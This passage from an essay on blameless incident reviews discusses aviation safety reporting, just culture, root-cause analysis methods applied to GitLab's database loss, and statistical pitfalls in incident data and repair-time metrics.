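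The benefit is hard to measure. In Denmark, for example, the aviation regulator saw many reports of aircraft straying onto runways and ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Private pilots were involved in 23 reported cases in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The campaign may have made pilots more careful, but reports may have risen in 2003 just because pilots had learned to file them, and part of the later fall could be because they lost interest. NASA warns that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample of what happens, so a rise or fall in reports is weak evidence about safety by itself.

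An organisation can also become safer without better reporting. FlightGlobal describes an audit in which European air traffic control had improved in every respect except how often people reported incidents and shared data. That doesn't refute the argument, since more reports might have improved safety further. But it does mean that honest reporting is one of several ways to find dangerous conditions, along with the tests and invariants described earlier. It may be the only way to find silent failures that no check covers.

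### What immunity costs

The premises alone don't establish that an organisation shouldn't punish honest accounts, because immunity can also weaken enforcement. Bond reports that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had to drop another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Bond thought this loophole removed the deterrent on which enforcement depends.

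His critics replied that the damage was smaller than it looked. John Burton, the congressman who ran the hearings, found that 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. In a sample of about 3,300 such queries from 1978, only 175 matched a report. And the airline with the blank forms was producing reports.

Under a compromise reached in 1979, NASA still keeps every name secret, and the FAA may not use a report to discipline anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA can now use evidence from elsewhere to investigate an incident and record a violation. It imposes no penalty if the pilot reported the incident within 10 days and has no earlier violation on record. Only the person who reports gets this protection.

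Reports kept coming after the blanket immunity was restricted, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* later described a rise from about 3,000 a year to 32,000. Air traffic also grew and more people heard of the system, so the increase doesn't prove that the restriction was harmless. But it suggests that people need a credible limit on the consequences they face, not complete immunity.

### Negligence

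Critics of blameless reviews often object that some people really are careless. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says that accidents happen not because people gamble and lose, but because they believe that the accident is impossible, that it has no connection with what they are doing, or that the likely benefit is well worth the risk. But someone who knowingly acts on the last of these beliefs is gambling. And if every action made sense to the person who took it, that is as true of reckless engineers as of careful ones, so we can't use it to decide whom to excuse.

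Under Reason's substitution test, reviewers ask whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing one person leaves the next likely to make the same mistake. The technician who missed one of Knight's eight servers would probably pass. The Friday Deploy describes a harder case, in which an engineer bypasses three warnings before a destructive command. Every example in the manual includes the option that switches the warnings off, so the engineer may have been following the documentation rather than showing bad judgement. When many people make the same mistake, the problem probably lies in the system, though someone who keeps causing incidents may be the problem themselves.

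The test doesn't specify who applies it. Houtman observes that somebody always has to draw the line, and that its position varies. The more training a profession gives its members, the sooner a court will call a lapse gross negligence. He discusses a proposal by the legal scholar van Dijk to limit negligence mainly to conscious rule-breaking, which would protect people who make ordinary slips. Allspaw would let the engineers who do the work tell managers where the line is, because managers often don't know how the work is done, but colleagues may be too lenient with one another.

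Keeping the review separate from discipline, as in the 1979 compromise, is more practical. A company can forbid managers to use anything from a review in a disciplinary case but allow them to open a case on other evidence, such as an access log that shows deliberate theft. This is hard when the same manager runs both. The FAA had to bring in NASA because pilots didn't trust the FAA to keep the two apart, and few software companies have an equivalent outsider.

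### Blame that comes back

J. Paul Reed argues on TechBeacon that no review is ever really blameless. He says people evolved to blame as a way to get rid of pain and discomfort, so telling them to stop only makes them hide it. He wants reviews to be "blame-aware", meaning that participants admit they feel like blaming someone, allow some of that feeling, and then return to how the incident happened.

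Reed's evidence for the biology is a talk by the social work researcher Brené Brown, which is thin support for a claim about millions of years of evolution. But his practical advice doesn't depend on the biology. He describes a company whose reviews stayed hostile although its managers had tried to improve them. A senior vice president was holding a separate weekly meeting at which his subordinates had to explain outages and "take responsibility". They arrived at every review with a reason to collect evidence against one another, and no rule for the review itself could have fixed that.

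Reed also notices that engineers often blame themselves. Saying "I should have been more careful" ends the inquiry as quickly as an accusation does, even though it sounds honest. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* recommends asking "what did you think was happening?" instead of "why did you do that?", because "why" makes people justify themselves. Code for America's engineers had held supposedly blameless reviews for years, but the person running them admitted that some hadn't felt blameless. The facilitators now repeat the purpose at the start of every meeting. Allspaw also expects bias to persist and tells reviewers to work against it, so he and Reed seem to disagree mainly about the name.

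### Managers and missing names

A blameless tone can also protect managers whose decisions contributed to an outage, such as a director who cancelled the backup tests to save money. The new view should in principle prevent this, because it looks for causes in budgets, deadlines and staffing as well as in what the engineer typed. But managers often choose the reviewers and decide which findings to act on, and they may prefer a finding about a confusing tool to one about their own decision.

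In aviation, too, some of Bond's critics suspected that the FAA wanted to weaken ASRS because its findings might cast doubt on FAA policy. NASA warns that a company that runs its own reporting system may be tempted to suppress findings that make it look bad. Managers may also be poor judges of how safe their staff feel. In July 2007, AeroSafety World quoted a senior FAA official who said his organisation had a very strong safety culture, and a representative of the controllers' union who said it had a culture of blame and punishment. A company that wants to know whether its reviews are blameless should ask the people on call, preferably anonymously.

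The wording of a review can also protect people. PagerDuty advises reviewers to refer to an unspecified responder, since anyone could have made the same mistake. This helps in a tense meeting. But if the written report does the same, with sentences like "a change went out", readers can't tell who decided on the change, what that person knew, or whether anyone else had a say. The Friday Deploy mentions teams that go further and refuse to discuss a mistake at all because "we can't talk about what Chuck did". This spares Chuck criticism, but it also prevents the team from examining what misled him.

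Writers can avoid both problems by naming roles and decisions. A review of the installation at Knight, for example, could say that a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and that the firm's procedures didn't require a second person to check. "The new code went to seven of the eight servers" leaves out the technician and the procedures, while "a careless technician forgot a server" assigns blame without explaining the mistake. Reviewers can then ask who was responsible for those procedures and what that person knew about the risk.

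## What counts as the cause of an incident

Knight's loss depended on more than the missed server. The old code was still installed nine years after the firm stopped using it, the new code reused the old code's flag, and nobody acted on the 97 emails. If any of these had been different, Knight would probably have traded normally that morning. Reviewers could call any of them the cause, and their choice would largely determine what the firm repaired.

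### How a review proceeds

Etsy trained its own staff to lead reviews. Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg (2016), in *Debriefing Facilitation Guide*, describe the method they taught. Google's *Example Postmortem*, which contains the Shakespeare search incident, doubles as a template for the written report. Together they give roughly this procedure:

1. The team saves the logs, graphs and chat messages from the incident.
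2. The people closest to the incident write a first timeline. A facilitator who had no part in it looks for the points where somebody made a decision.
3. The facilitator talks beforehand to the people whom others might blame, finds out what worries them and reassures them that they can speak safely.
4. Everyone who appears in the timeline meets for about an hour, and spends 35 to 40 minutes going through it. The facilitator asks what people saw, what they expected and which other options they considered. Anyone who thinks of a repair writes it down for later, because the rest of the timeline often makes it pointless.
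5. The group agrees that the timeline is accurate, then collects lessons and ideas for repairs.
6. A few people who know the systems think about these ideas for about two working days before choosing among them. In Google's template, each repair has an owner and a type, such as preventing a repeat or limiting the damage.
7. The team publishes the report to the whole company.

Google's template also has a line for how the team detected the failure. In the Shakespeare example, a monitor paged the engineer on call about a minute after the outage began.

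Google and Etsy disagree about what a review is for. Google considers a review without repairs ineffective. Allspaw and colleagues at Etsy say that the goal is to learn and that a good review may produce no repairs. They count a review as a success if at least one person learned something that will affect future work and at least half of the attendees would come to another. A company could easily meet this standard every month while the same job kept failing. But they have a good reason to distrust hasty repairs, which often just add another graph to a crowded screen. Google's template has a similar warning about "knee-jerk" repairs.

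### What people knew at the time

Allspaw and colleagues tell facilitators to ask "how" rather than "why", partly because of **hindsight bias**. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in experiments published in 1975. He gave people a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century, and four possible outcomes. One group didn't learn how the war ended. The other four groups each read that a different outcome had occurred, so three of them read something false. Everyone then used the description to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

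People who had read about an outcome gave it a higher probability than people whose description had no ending. They also differed over which facts in the description were important. Fischhoff then asked other participants to answer as though they didn't know the outcome, and their estimates still leaned towards it. So telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough.

Reviewing one's own servers is quite different from estimating the odds of an obscure war, so hindsight bias may be weaker or stronger in an incident review. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook calls it the main obstacle to investigating accidents, but he offers no measurements.

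GitLab's main database server was db1.cluster.gitlab.com and its standby was db2.cluster.gitlab.com, and an engineer wiped the wrong one. Asking how engineers normally told the two apart is more useful than asking the obvious question in hindsight, why this engineer didn't check the name, because the answer also applies to the next person who has to do it. In *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (Kitchen Soap, 2014), Allspaw advises reviewers to hear people's accounts before showing them any records, so that they don't fit their memories to the data.

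### Triggers, root causes and latent conditions

In the Shakespeare example, people searched for a word from the new sonnet that appeared in none of the known works. Each search that found nothing used a file descriptor and never released it. A program has a limited number of these handles for open files. Such searches were normally too rare to matter, but news of the sonnet had increased traffic 88-fold, and the servers ran out of descriptors and crashed.

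The **trigger** is the event that sets off an incident at a particular moment, here the sudden increase in traffic. The **contributing factors** are all the conditions that together produced the incident, including the traffic, the leak and the sonnet's absence from the search index.

A **latent condition**, like the leak, is a contributing factor that was present before the incident without causing visible trouble. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues call these latent failures in *Behind Human Error* and discuss why they can exist without leading to accidents. "Latent condition" is broader than "dormant fault" because it can also describe a problem in an organisation, such as nobody being responsible for testing the backups.

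The term **root cause** is disputed. In everyday use it means the single underlying cause of an incident. Google defines it as a defect in software or in an organisation that, if repaired, gives confidence that the incident won't happen again in the same way. An incident can have several root causes under this definition, and *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) also allows for more than one.

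### Five whys at GitLab

The best-known way to look for a root cause is the **five whys**. According to Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys*, the Japanese industrialist Sakichi Toyoda came up with it in the 1930s. He asked why a problem had occurred, then why that had occurred, and so on, and usually reached the root cause by the fifth answer. Google's template recommends the method, and GitLab used it in its review of the lost database.

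The trouble at GitLab began more than four hours before the deletion, when load on the main database rose. By about 23:00 the standby had fallen so far behind that the engineers had to rebuild it. They wiped its data directory and started a program to copy everything from the main server, but the program hung and printed nothing useful.

They changed some settings and tried again, but it still seemed to hang. It was actually waiting for the main server to start sending data, which is normal. GitLab's instructions didn't mention this, and an engineer who knew about it was away that night. One of the engineers present suspected that files from the earlier attempts were in the way and decided to wipe the standby's directory again, but ran the command on the main server. GitLab (2017) wrote in its first public account that only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes were left.

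GitLab asked five questions about the outage:

1. Why was the site down? Somebody had accidentally deleted the main server's database directory instead of the standby's.
2. Why was anybody deleting a directory? The standby had stopped copying data, and rebuilding it required an empty directory. Engineers had to do this by hand, with poor instructions.
3. Why had the standby stopped copying? Under the heavy load, the main server discarded records of changes before the standby had received them.
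4. Why was the load so heavy? Spam had increased, and a background job was deleting a GitLab employee's account with all its data.
5. Why was it deleting an employee's account? A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and the system for handling such reports made it easy to overlook the details.

Each answer is true, but it is odd to end the inquiry with a troll. GitLab did plan to improve its handling of abuse reports, which seems worthwhile, but the next surge in load could have a different cause.

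The chain also misses the mix-up between the servers. The first answer contains two facts, that somebody deleted a directory and that it was on the wrong machine, but the second question follows up only on the deletion. Allspaw objects to the five whys because reviewers have to pick one answer before they can ask the next question, and they lose whatever the other answers would have led to.

GitLab's engineers weren't so strict. Near the top of their list of repairs is one that none of the five answers leads to. It changes the command prompt, the text in front of each line an engineer types, to show more clearly which server the engineer is on.

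### Why nobody knew about the backups

GitLab also listed eight questions about why restoring the site took more than 18 hours. They don't really form a chain, since several follow from the same answer. Four concern the backups. For three of these, GitLab again cited the mismatched copying program and the unauthenticated emails that the mail server rejected, and added that the job had no other way to report an error. The fourth was why nobody had tested the backups regularly, and GitLab answered that nobody was responsible for doing so.

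The repairs differ depending on which question they answer:

| Question | Possible repair | Would it reveal another broken backup? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did an engineer delete the main database? | Clearer command prompts | No |
| | Better instructions for rebuilding a standby | No |
| | More careful handling of abuse reports | No |
| Why did nobody know that the backups were failing? | Authenticated warning emails | Only if the job runs and detects its own error |
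| | A monitor that shows the age of the newest backup | Yes, if the backup is missing or old |
| | Automatic trial restores | Yes, even if the backup is recent but unusable |
| | An owner for the safety of the data | Not directly, but the owner can act on the results |

All of these except the authenticated emails were on GitLab's list of repairs or among its other plans. If GitLab had investigated only the deletion, it could have made the first three repairs and the backup job would still have failed every night. The other repairs address that silent failure, though they wouldn't have stopped an engineer from typing a command on the wrong server.

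These fixes aren't equally good at exposing the next silent failure. Installing the right version of the copying program gets the backups working again, but the next fault could be just as silent. Authenticated emails would report some future faults, but not a job that never starts, as happened with the small company's script. A monitor that shows the age of the newest backup would reveal that backups had stopped, whatever the cause. When GitLab published its review, its new public monitor showed that the newest backup was three days old. The engineers had paused the job while they rebuilt the standbys, and they explained this to readers.

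GitLab could also have made the delete command safer. It decided against this because a safer command would protect only against misuse of that command, and a disk can also lose data by itself. It preferred to make mistakes easy to recover from. That priority seems right to me only when recovery works, which is why the trial restores are so important.

### Layers with holes

James Reason, whose idea of a just culture influenced blameless reviews, pictured an organisation's defences as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses, and an accident happens when they line up. An operator's mistake opens a hole briefly, while latent conditions, such as a missing test or a shortage of staff, can keep holes open for years. Reviewers who use this model ask why each defence failed to stop the accident.

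GitLab had four possible ways to recover a database: the standby, the daily backup, snapshots of the disks in Azure, and the snapshots it made to give its test servers realistic data. Only the last worked. If four defences each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all four fail together one time in 10,000, a risk most companies would probably accept.

But GitLab's defences weren't independent. The engineers had wiped the standby as part of the same repair that led to the deletion. GitLab had never switched on the Azure snapshots for its database servers, partly because it assumed its other backups were sufficient. The silent failure of the daily backup therefore helped keep a second defence out of use. If one defence always fails when another does, the chance that all four fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

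In *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012), Allspaw accepts that Reason's Swiss cheese model captures several causes at once. He objects that it is still linear, which can encourage people to think that closing one hole will make them safe. The model also shows defences as separate slices, which is a poor way to represent defences that depend on one another.

### The missing control

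Nancy Leveson, an engineer at M.I.T., treats accidents as a problem of control in her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). A controller, which can be a program, a person or a department, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It uses the feedback to estimate the state of the process. If the estimate is wrong, the controller can do damage even when no part is broken. For example, a thermostat whose sensor sits next to a lamp will let the house get cold.

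Leveson's method for reviewing accidents with this model is **CAST**, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. Investigators state what should never have happened and which rule should have prevented it. They draw a diagram of who controls what and how information gets back to each controller. Then they ask why each controller's actions seemed right and why they weren't enough, and look for problems that affect several controllers at once.

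The blog Entropic Thoughts criticises a conventional analysis and then uses CAST on a software accident. The conventional analysis left out why someone had turned on incompatible settings, and why this was possible, because someone decided that the root cause was already known.

GitLab didn't use CAST, but its account is detailed enough to try the method on the backups:

1. The loss to prevent is the loss of customers' data. The rule is that a recent, usable copy must always exist.
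2. A scheduler starts the backup job, which is supposed to put a copy into storage. If the job breaks, the engineers are supposed to repair it.
3. The engineers' feedback consists of emails that the job sends only when it fails. No email therefore looks the same as a good backup, and every email bounces.
4. The engineers believe that the backups work. Leaving the Azure snapshots off seems reasonable to them, because that decision relies on the same belief.
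5. Nobody owns the procedure, so it is nobody's job to notice that the feedback is missing.

The missing controls are regular evidence that a good copy exists and a person who has to act when that evidence doesn't arrive. GitLab's eight questions led to much the same fixes, so CAST wasn't essential here. CAST's advantage is that it requires investigators to draw the feedback for every part of the system, whereas GitLab's reviewers had to think to ask why the backup failed silently. Its main disadvantage is the amount of work, which is hard to justify for a ten-minute outage.

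An investigator using CAST also has to stop somewhere. The next question would be why the backups had no owner. The reason isn't in GitLab's account, so the analysis ends there unless someone interviews the managers.

### Whether there is a root cause

Cook argues that calling anything the root cause of an accident is fundamentally wrong. Complex systems have many defences, so a disaster requires several faults. Each fault is necessary, but the disaster happens only when they all combine. He thinks people name a single cause because they need something or someone to blame. Cook was writing about patient safety. Allspaw recommended his argument to web engineers in Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009) and guessed that the claim about root causes would be controversial.

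Allspaw later argued that reviewers construct causes rather than find them, because they decide where to start asking and where to stop. He quotes Leveson, who says investigators may stop because they have reached a familiar kind of event or the first one that somebody can do something about, because they have run out of information, or because the answer is politically convenient. After identifying the troll, GitLab's reviewers could have gone on to ask why deleting one account put so much load on the database, or they could have asked instead why the company had only one standby.

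Surfing Complexity's *The problem with a root cause is that it explains too much* (2024) adds that latent conditions are also present while a system works. If each were enough to cause an outage, the system would always be down. GitLab's database, for instance, had run for almost a year without trouble with its connection limit set far too high. On the night of the deletion, the engineers raised another setting, and the database would not restart until they lowered the connection limit.

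The argument for root-cause analysis is that it ends in a definite repair. Google once had to retire a rack of servers, and its automation erased their disks but failed at a later step. When engineers ran the automation again, the list of servers left to erase was empty. A fault made the software treat an empty list as "no restriction", and within minutes it erased every server of that type worldwide. Reinstalling them took two days, though few users noticed because Google's main data centres took over. Google then spent several weeks adding checks to the automation. When a similar incident happened three years later, the earlier repairs greatly reduced how far and how fast it spread, according to Google. This is one case, reported by the company itself, but it is hard to see how Google would have been better off without identifying the fault.

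Google's definition of a root cause also avoids much of the criticism, because it allows several root causes and repairing them is only supposed to keep the incident from recurring "in the same way". Under that definition, it is sensible to stop at something the team can repair, as long as nobody claims that the inquiry had to end there.

Cook's own premise, that every contributing factor was necessary, supports making such repairs, because removing any one factor would have prevented the incident. It is harder to say how much a repair helps prevent other incidents. Suppose a system has ten latent conditions and any three of them together cause an outage. There are then 120 dangerous combinations of three. Repairing one condition leaves 84, a reduction of 30 per cent, but if the repair introduces a new condition, the number returns to 120.

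Cook believes this happens often. He writes that repairs after an accident usually make a system more complex, and that an identical accident was already very unlikely because the latent conditions keep changing. He gives no figures for either claim. The second claim doesn't always hold, since two airline crews made the same mistake on the same approach to Dulles within six weeks.

Naming causes also lets a company compare incidents. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of reviews from 2010 to 2017. New software releases triggered 37 per cent of the outages and configuration changes another 31 per cent, while hardware triggered only 2 per cent. This pattern is a strong argument for staged releases, and no single review could have revealed it. The figures for root causes are harder to interpret. Software accounts for 41 per cent, failures in the development process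 for 20 per cent and "complex system behaviors" for 17 per cent. Whether an outage counts as a software defect or as a failure to test for that defect depends on how far back the reviewers traced its causes.

At GitLab, the broken backups may not have caused any of the data loss. The backup job was meant to run every 24 hours, so even a working backup could have been older than the six-hour-old snapshot the team used. GitLab lists the backups as a reason recovery was slow. A review limited to the causes of the data loss might have left out the backup failure. But GitLab had made its snapshots for testing, and without them it would have had only the backups to recover the database from. Reviewers should also record dangerous conditions that made no difference this time.

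## What incident reviews find and what they miss

An incident review starts from a failure that somebody noticed, so engineers who read reviews to learn how their systems fail learn mostly about noticeable failures. Silent failures are underrepresented, especially the longest-lasting ones. GitLab's backup job, for example, could have gone on failing for years without a review if nobody had deleted the company's database.

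An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. A company launches a service, and 100 failures begin in January:

- 60 trigger an alert at once.
- 20 are silent, and somebody notices them after a month.
- 20 are silent, and nobody will notice them for three years.

By December the company has reviewed 80 failures. A quarter of these were silent, compared with 40 per cent of all failures. The error in duration is much larger. The reviewed silent failures took a month to notice, but the average for all 40 silent failures is 18.5 months. The other 20 may never be reviewed, because by the time they are noticed, after three years, the company may have replaced the service or deleted the logs.

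Let p be the share of failures that are silent, a the fraction of silent failures that the company reviews, and b the fraction of other failures that it reviews. Silent failures then make up

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

of its reviews. In the example, p is 0.4, a is 0.5 and b is 1, which gives 25 per cent. But if the company reviewed only one silent failure in ten, the same 25 per cent would mean that 77 per cent of its failures were silent. Nobody can tell these situations apart from the reviews alone, because a is unknown.

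A failure that someone notices still enters a collection only if somebody considers it worth a review and finishes writing one, and outsiders see only what the company publishes. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing incidents, contains 950 public reports from five cloud systems, 429 of them from Atlassian. *CloudIR-Bench* describes its data as at least as representative as companies' private data. The data covers more than one company, but includes only failures that a company chose to describe in public.

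### Detection in large collections

Researchers have studied Microsoft's central record of incidents several times. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examined severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) covered incidents in more than 300 services during 2022. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in services that run generative AI models with those in Microsoft's other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024.

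| Study | Incidents counted | What monitoring missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | 152 severe incidents in Teams, all with complete reviews | Detection failed in 36%; in another 12% it was unclear |
| Ganatra and colleagues | All recorded incidents in 306 services | Monitors did not find 3.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Incidents in generative AI services | People found 38.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Incidents in other cloud services | People found 13.7% |

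These figures all come from one company but range from 3 to 38 per cent, mainly because the studies count different things. The 3.3 per cent is a share of all recorded incidents, including minor ones and false alarms, and each false alarm from a monitor adds to the number of incidents credited to monitors. The Teams study includes only severe incidents, and its figure is higher partly because some of those presumably became severe when nobody caught them early. It also left out about 35 per cent of incidents because their reviews were incomplete. Neither figure is therefore the probability that Microsoft's monitoring will detect a given failure.

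Satarin (2023), in slides with the same title as the Teams study, breaks down the reasons for missed detection. A monitor had a bug in 10.5 per cent of the 152 incidents, no monitor existed in 8.6 per cent, and in another 8.6 per cent the service didn't record the data that a monitor would have needed. Current monitoring couldn't have detected 4.6 per cent, and external effects account for the other 4 per cent. The study also found that 70 per cent of the incidents without a monitor came from code bugs, and concluded that better testing would help more there than better monitoring. That advice may be right, but only 13 incidents had no monitor, so it is based on about nine cases.

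Ganatra and colleagues analysed 579 completed repairs to monitoring that came out of incident reviews. In 40 per cent of these, the team had no monitor for the problem, in 18 per cent it lacked the necessary data, and in 13 per cent the alert rule was wrong, for example because its threshold was too high. Of the new monitors, 45 per cent checked behaviour specific to one service and 29 per cent were general health checks, which fits Lou and colleagues' findings on broken promises.

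About 27 per cent of the incidents behind these repairs led to outages. The share was 41 per cent where the alert rule was wrong and 26 per cent where the monitor was missing. In many of the outages, a monitor had first raised a less serious alert, but the engineer on call had no guide explaining what it meant and did nothing.

Ganatra and colleagues found that incidents customers reported took, on average, about 10.7 times as long to detect as those monitors reported, and about a tenth of them took more than 46 times as long. They removed the longest and shortest 5 per cent of cases before averaging, which makes the average steadier but excludes the failures that went undetected longest.

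They also mention that engineers create many monitors ad hoc, mostly as repairs after an incident. This makes the selection problem worse over time. A noticed failure leads to a review, and the review leads to a monitor that makes the same kind of failure even easier to notice, while kinds of failure that nobody has noticed yet get no monitor.

In Chen and colleagues' study, monitors missed more incidents in AI services than in other services, and 11.0 per cent of the incidents they did report were false alarms, compared with 3.8 per cent for other services. This may be partly because the AI services were newer, with 45.9 per cent still in development or preview. Another reason is that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of service. In 14.5 per cent of the severe incidents, the main symptom was bad output that the service returned without any error. The data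 ends in February 2024, so the rates may have changed since.

Less evidence is available from outside Microsoft. Google's statistics on triggers and root causes contain no figures on detection. Software was the root cause of 41 per cent of Google's outages, which agrees with *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), a summary of a study of severe Azure incidents, in which bugs caused about 40 per cent. But both collections include only failures that somebody noticed. Hardware triggered only 2 per cent of Google's outages, but a processor that occasionally returns a wrong number would rarely be counted.

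Srivastava's *State of Production Reliability Report* describes a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 operations staff. At 78 per cent of their organisations, at least one incident had triggered no alert, and customers were the first to discover almost 40 per cent of incidents. NeuBird, which ran the survey, sells software to operations teams and benefits from alarming results. The 78 per cent figure is also less dramatic than it sounds, since any organisation that runs for long enough will have at least one such incident.

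Records that don't come from reviews provide a partial check. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compiles the outage reports that users send to sites such as Downdetector alongside the operators' own reports. Two such lists can also give a rough estimate of how many failures are missing from both. Suppose an operator lists 80 failures, users list 50, and 40 failures are on both lists. Users noticed half of the operator's 80. If the lists are independent, users also noticed half of all failures, so there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 90, which leaves about 10 that nobody recorded. This estimate is probably too low for silent failures, because a failure that is hard for users to notice is often hard for the operator to notice too.

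### Why average repair time misleads

Many companies judge their progress by mean time to repair (MTTR). The best-known critique of this measure comes from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public incident reports. Its first edition, in 2021, contained 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. Teams resolved 53 per cent of the incidents within two hours, InfoQ reports, but a few lasted far longer, and these largely determine the mean.

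Suppose a team has ten incidents in a year. Nine take an hour to repair and one takes 41 hours, so the mean repair time is 5 hours. The next year the team repairs nine incidents in half an hour each, but the tenth takes 51 hours. The mean rises to about 5.6 hours, although the team was twice as fast in nine cases out of ten.

In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used repeated random simulation to show that the mean is a poor basis for decisions, even with much more data. His three data sets contained 103, 173 and 609 incidents for 2019, according to Nash's slides on the VOID.

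A short calculation shows why even these aren't enough. Incident durations roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations form a bell curve. Say the median repair takes an hour and about two thirds of repairs take between 13 minutes and 4.5 hours. The standard error of the mean, as a share of the mean itself, is then about

2.9 / √n

for n incidents. With 173 incidents that is 22 per cent, and with 609 it is 12 per cent. A company that really became 10 per cent faster could easily see its mean go up.

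*Measuring Incidents* accepts that the mean misleads but objects to giving up measurement. It recommends using the median or the geometric mean to describe a typical case, and looking at the longest few per cent separately. That seems the better conclusion. In the ten-incident example, the median correctly falls from an hour to half an hour. But the median hardly changes when a rare failure lasts two years instead of two days, so the longest cases need a separate figure.

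Duration is also a poor guide to harm. In its second report, which covered nearly 10,000 incidents, Verica found no relation between how long an incident lasted and how bad it was. De Vesine and Luck, who work on reliability at the software company Datadog, warn that simply counting incidents also creates perverse incentives. A team can lower its count most easily by declaring fewer incidents.

Better detection can make all these numbers look worse. In the hypothetical company with 100 failures, the average time to detect in the first year's reviews is about a week. Then a new check finds the 20 long-lasting failures, each a year after it began. Incidents rise from 80 to 100 and the average time to detect rises to about 11 weeks, so a manager who looked only at these figures might remove the check.

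### Whether reviews prevent later incidents

Google writes that a truly blameless review culture makes systems more reliable, but it bases this on its own experience and gives no figures. In LeadDev's *5 takeaways from running 50 postmortems* (2024), a former Etsy facilitator admits that the value of a review is hard to quantify. The facilitator considers a review successful if, when a similar incident begins six months later, somebody remembers the right command or the right expert to ask and stops it from growing. Such successes are hard to count because an incident stopped early may never get a review.

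The best quantitative evidence comes from research on debriefs, short discussions in which people review a task they have just done. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 individuals or teams. Those who held debriefs outperformed those who didn't by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. Without three samples that had unusually large effects, the difference was 0.54.

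Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their main result as a 25 per cent improvement. Their percentages match a conversion from standard deviations into ranks. A person 0.67 standard deviations above a group's average does better than about 75 per cent of the group, 25 percentage points more than an average member. So the figure doesn't mean that people worked 25 per cent better or made 25 per cent fewer mistakes.

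The effect is still substantial for sessions that averaged 18 minutes. Participants worked in medicine in 28 of the 46 samples, and the effect was about the same in the rest. Studies that used objective measures found a smaller effect (0.58) than those that used people's ratings (1.07). Debriefs with a facilitator worked three times as well as those without, but only two samples lacked one.

This evidence has several limitations when applied to software. Many of the studies didn't assign people to groups at random, so better teams may have been more likely to hold debriefs. Forty of the samples used simulated tasks. Participants usually practised a task, discussed it and tried again, while an engineering team may never see the same outage twice. The studies also measured task performance, not the number of later incidents. The results make it plausible that discussing an incident helps engineers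 handle the next one, but they don't show whether it helps prevent one.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if its purpose was to learn and not to punish. They had no punitive debriefs for comparison, so their analysis can't show how much of the benefit of debriefs comes from the absence of punishment.

A direct test would compare incidents in software teams with and without reviews, but it would need many teams. Suppose a team without reviews has ten serious incidents a year and reviews would prevent two of them. A yearly count of ten typically varies by about three by chance, so a fall from ten to eight in one team means little. Even if the teams were otherwise alike, a study would need to observe roughly 35 in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Reviews might also encourage people to report more incidents, which would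 hide part of the benefit. A before-and-after account such as that of Google's disk-erasing automation can show that one repair limited one later incident, but not how often that happens.

A review can't change the system if nobody carries out the repairs it recommends. In Ganatra and colleagues' data, teams gave more than 85 per cent of monitoring repairs high or medium priority, but the study deliberately included only repairs they had finished, so it can't show how many they abandoned. Google advises teams to agree on targets for completing repairs and to weigh the repairs against work on new features. A company that does this can calculate its completion rate, which is more useful than a count of its reviews.

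### Looking beyond noticed failures

Some practices give engineers a chance to learn about failures that would never trigger an ordinary review.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused harm but didn't. The GitLab incident would have been a near miss if the engineer had typed the delete command on the wrong server but read the server's name just before pressing Enter. A review could then have led to the same clearer command prompt without GitLab losing any data.

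Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than failures that do damage. If one dangerous mistake in 20 does damage, a company that also reviews the other 19 has 20 times as many cases to learn from. Near misses also show which defences work. Van Steen and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should study the cyberattacks they stopped as well as those that succeeded. Reviewers should ask whether a defence worked as intended or the company was lucky. The Etsy facilitator often saw the phrase "just happened to be" in timelines, for instance about someone who was online when the database machines ran out of memory. The facilitator rightly wants to celebrate these people, but a reviewer should also ask who would have noticed the problem if they had been offline.

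Aviation has the most experience with near misses, and some reports there have led to specific fixes, such as the changed procedure at Las Vegas. These cases show that near-miss reports can reveal real dangers, but without a control group they don't show how many accidents the reports prevent. The reports are also a selective sample, because someone has to recognise the near miss and be willing to admit it. For example, an engineer who never learns that the backups were broken for a week can't report it.

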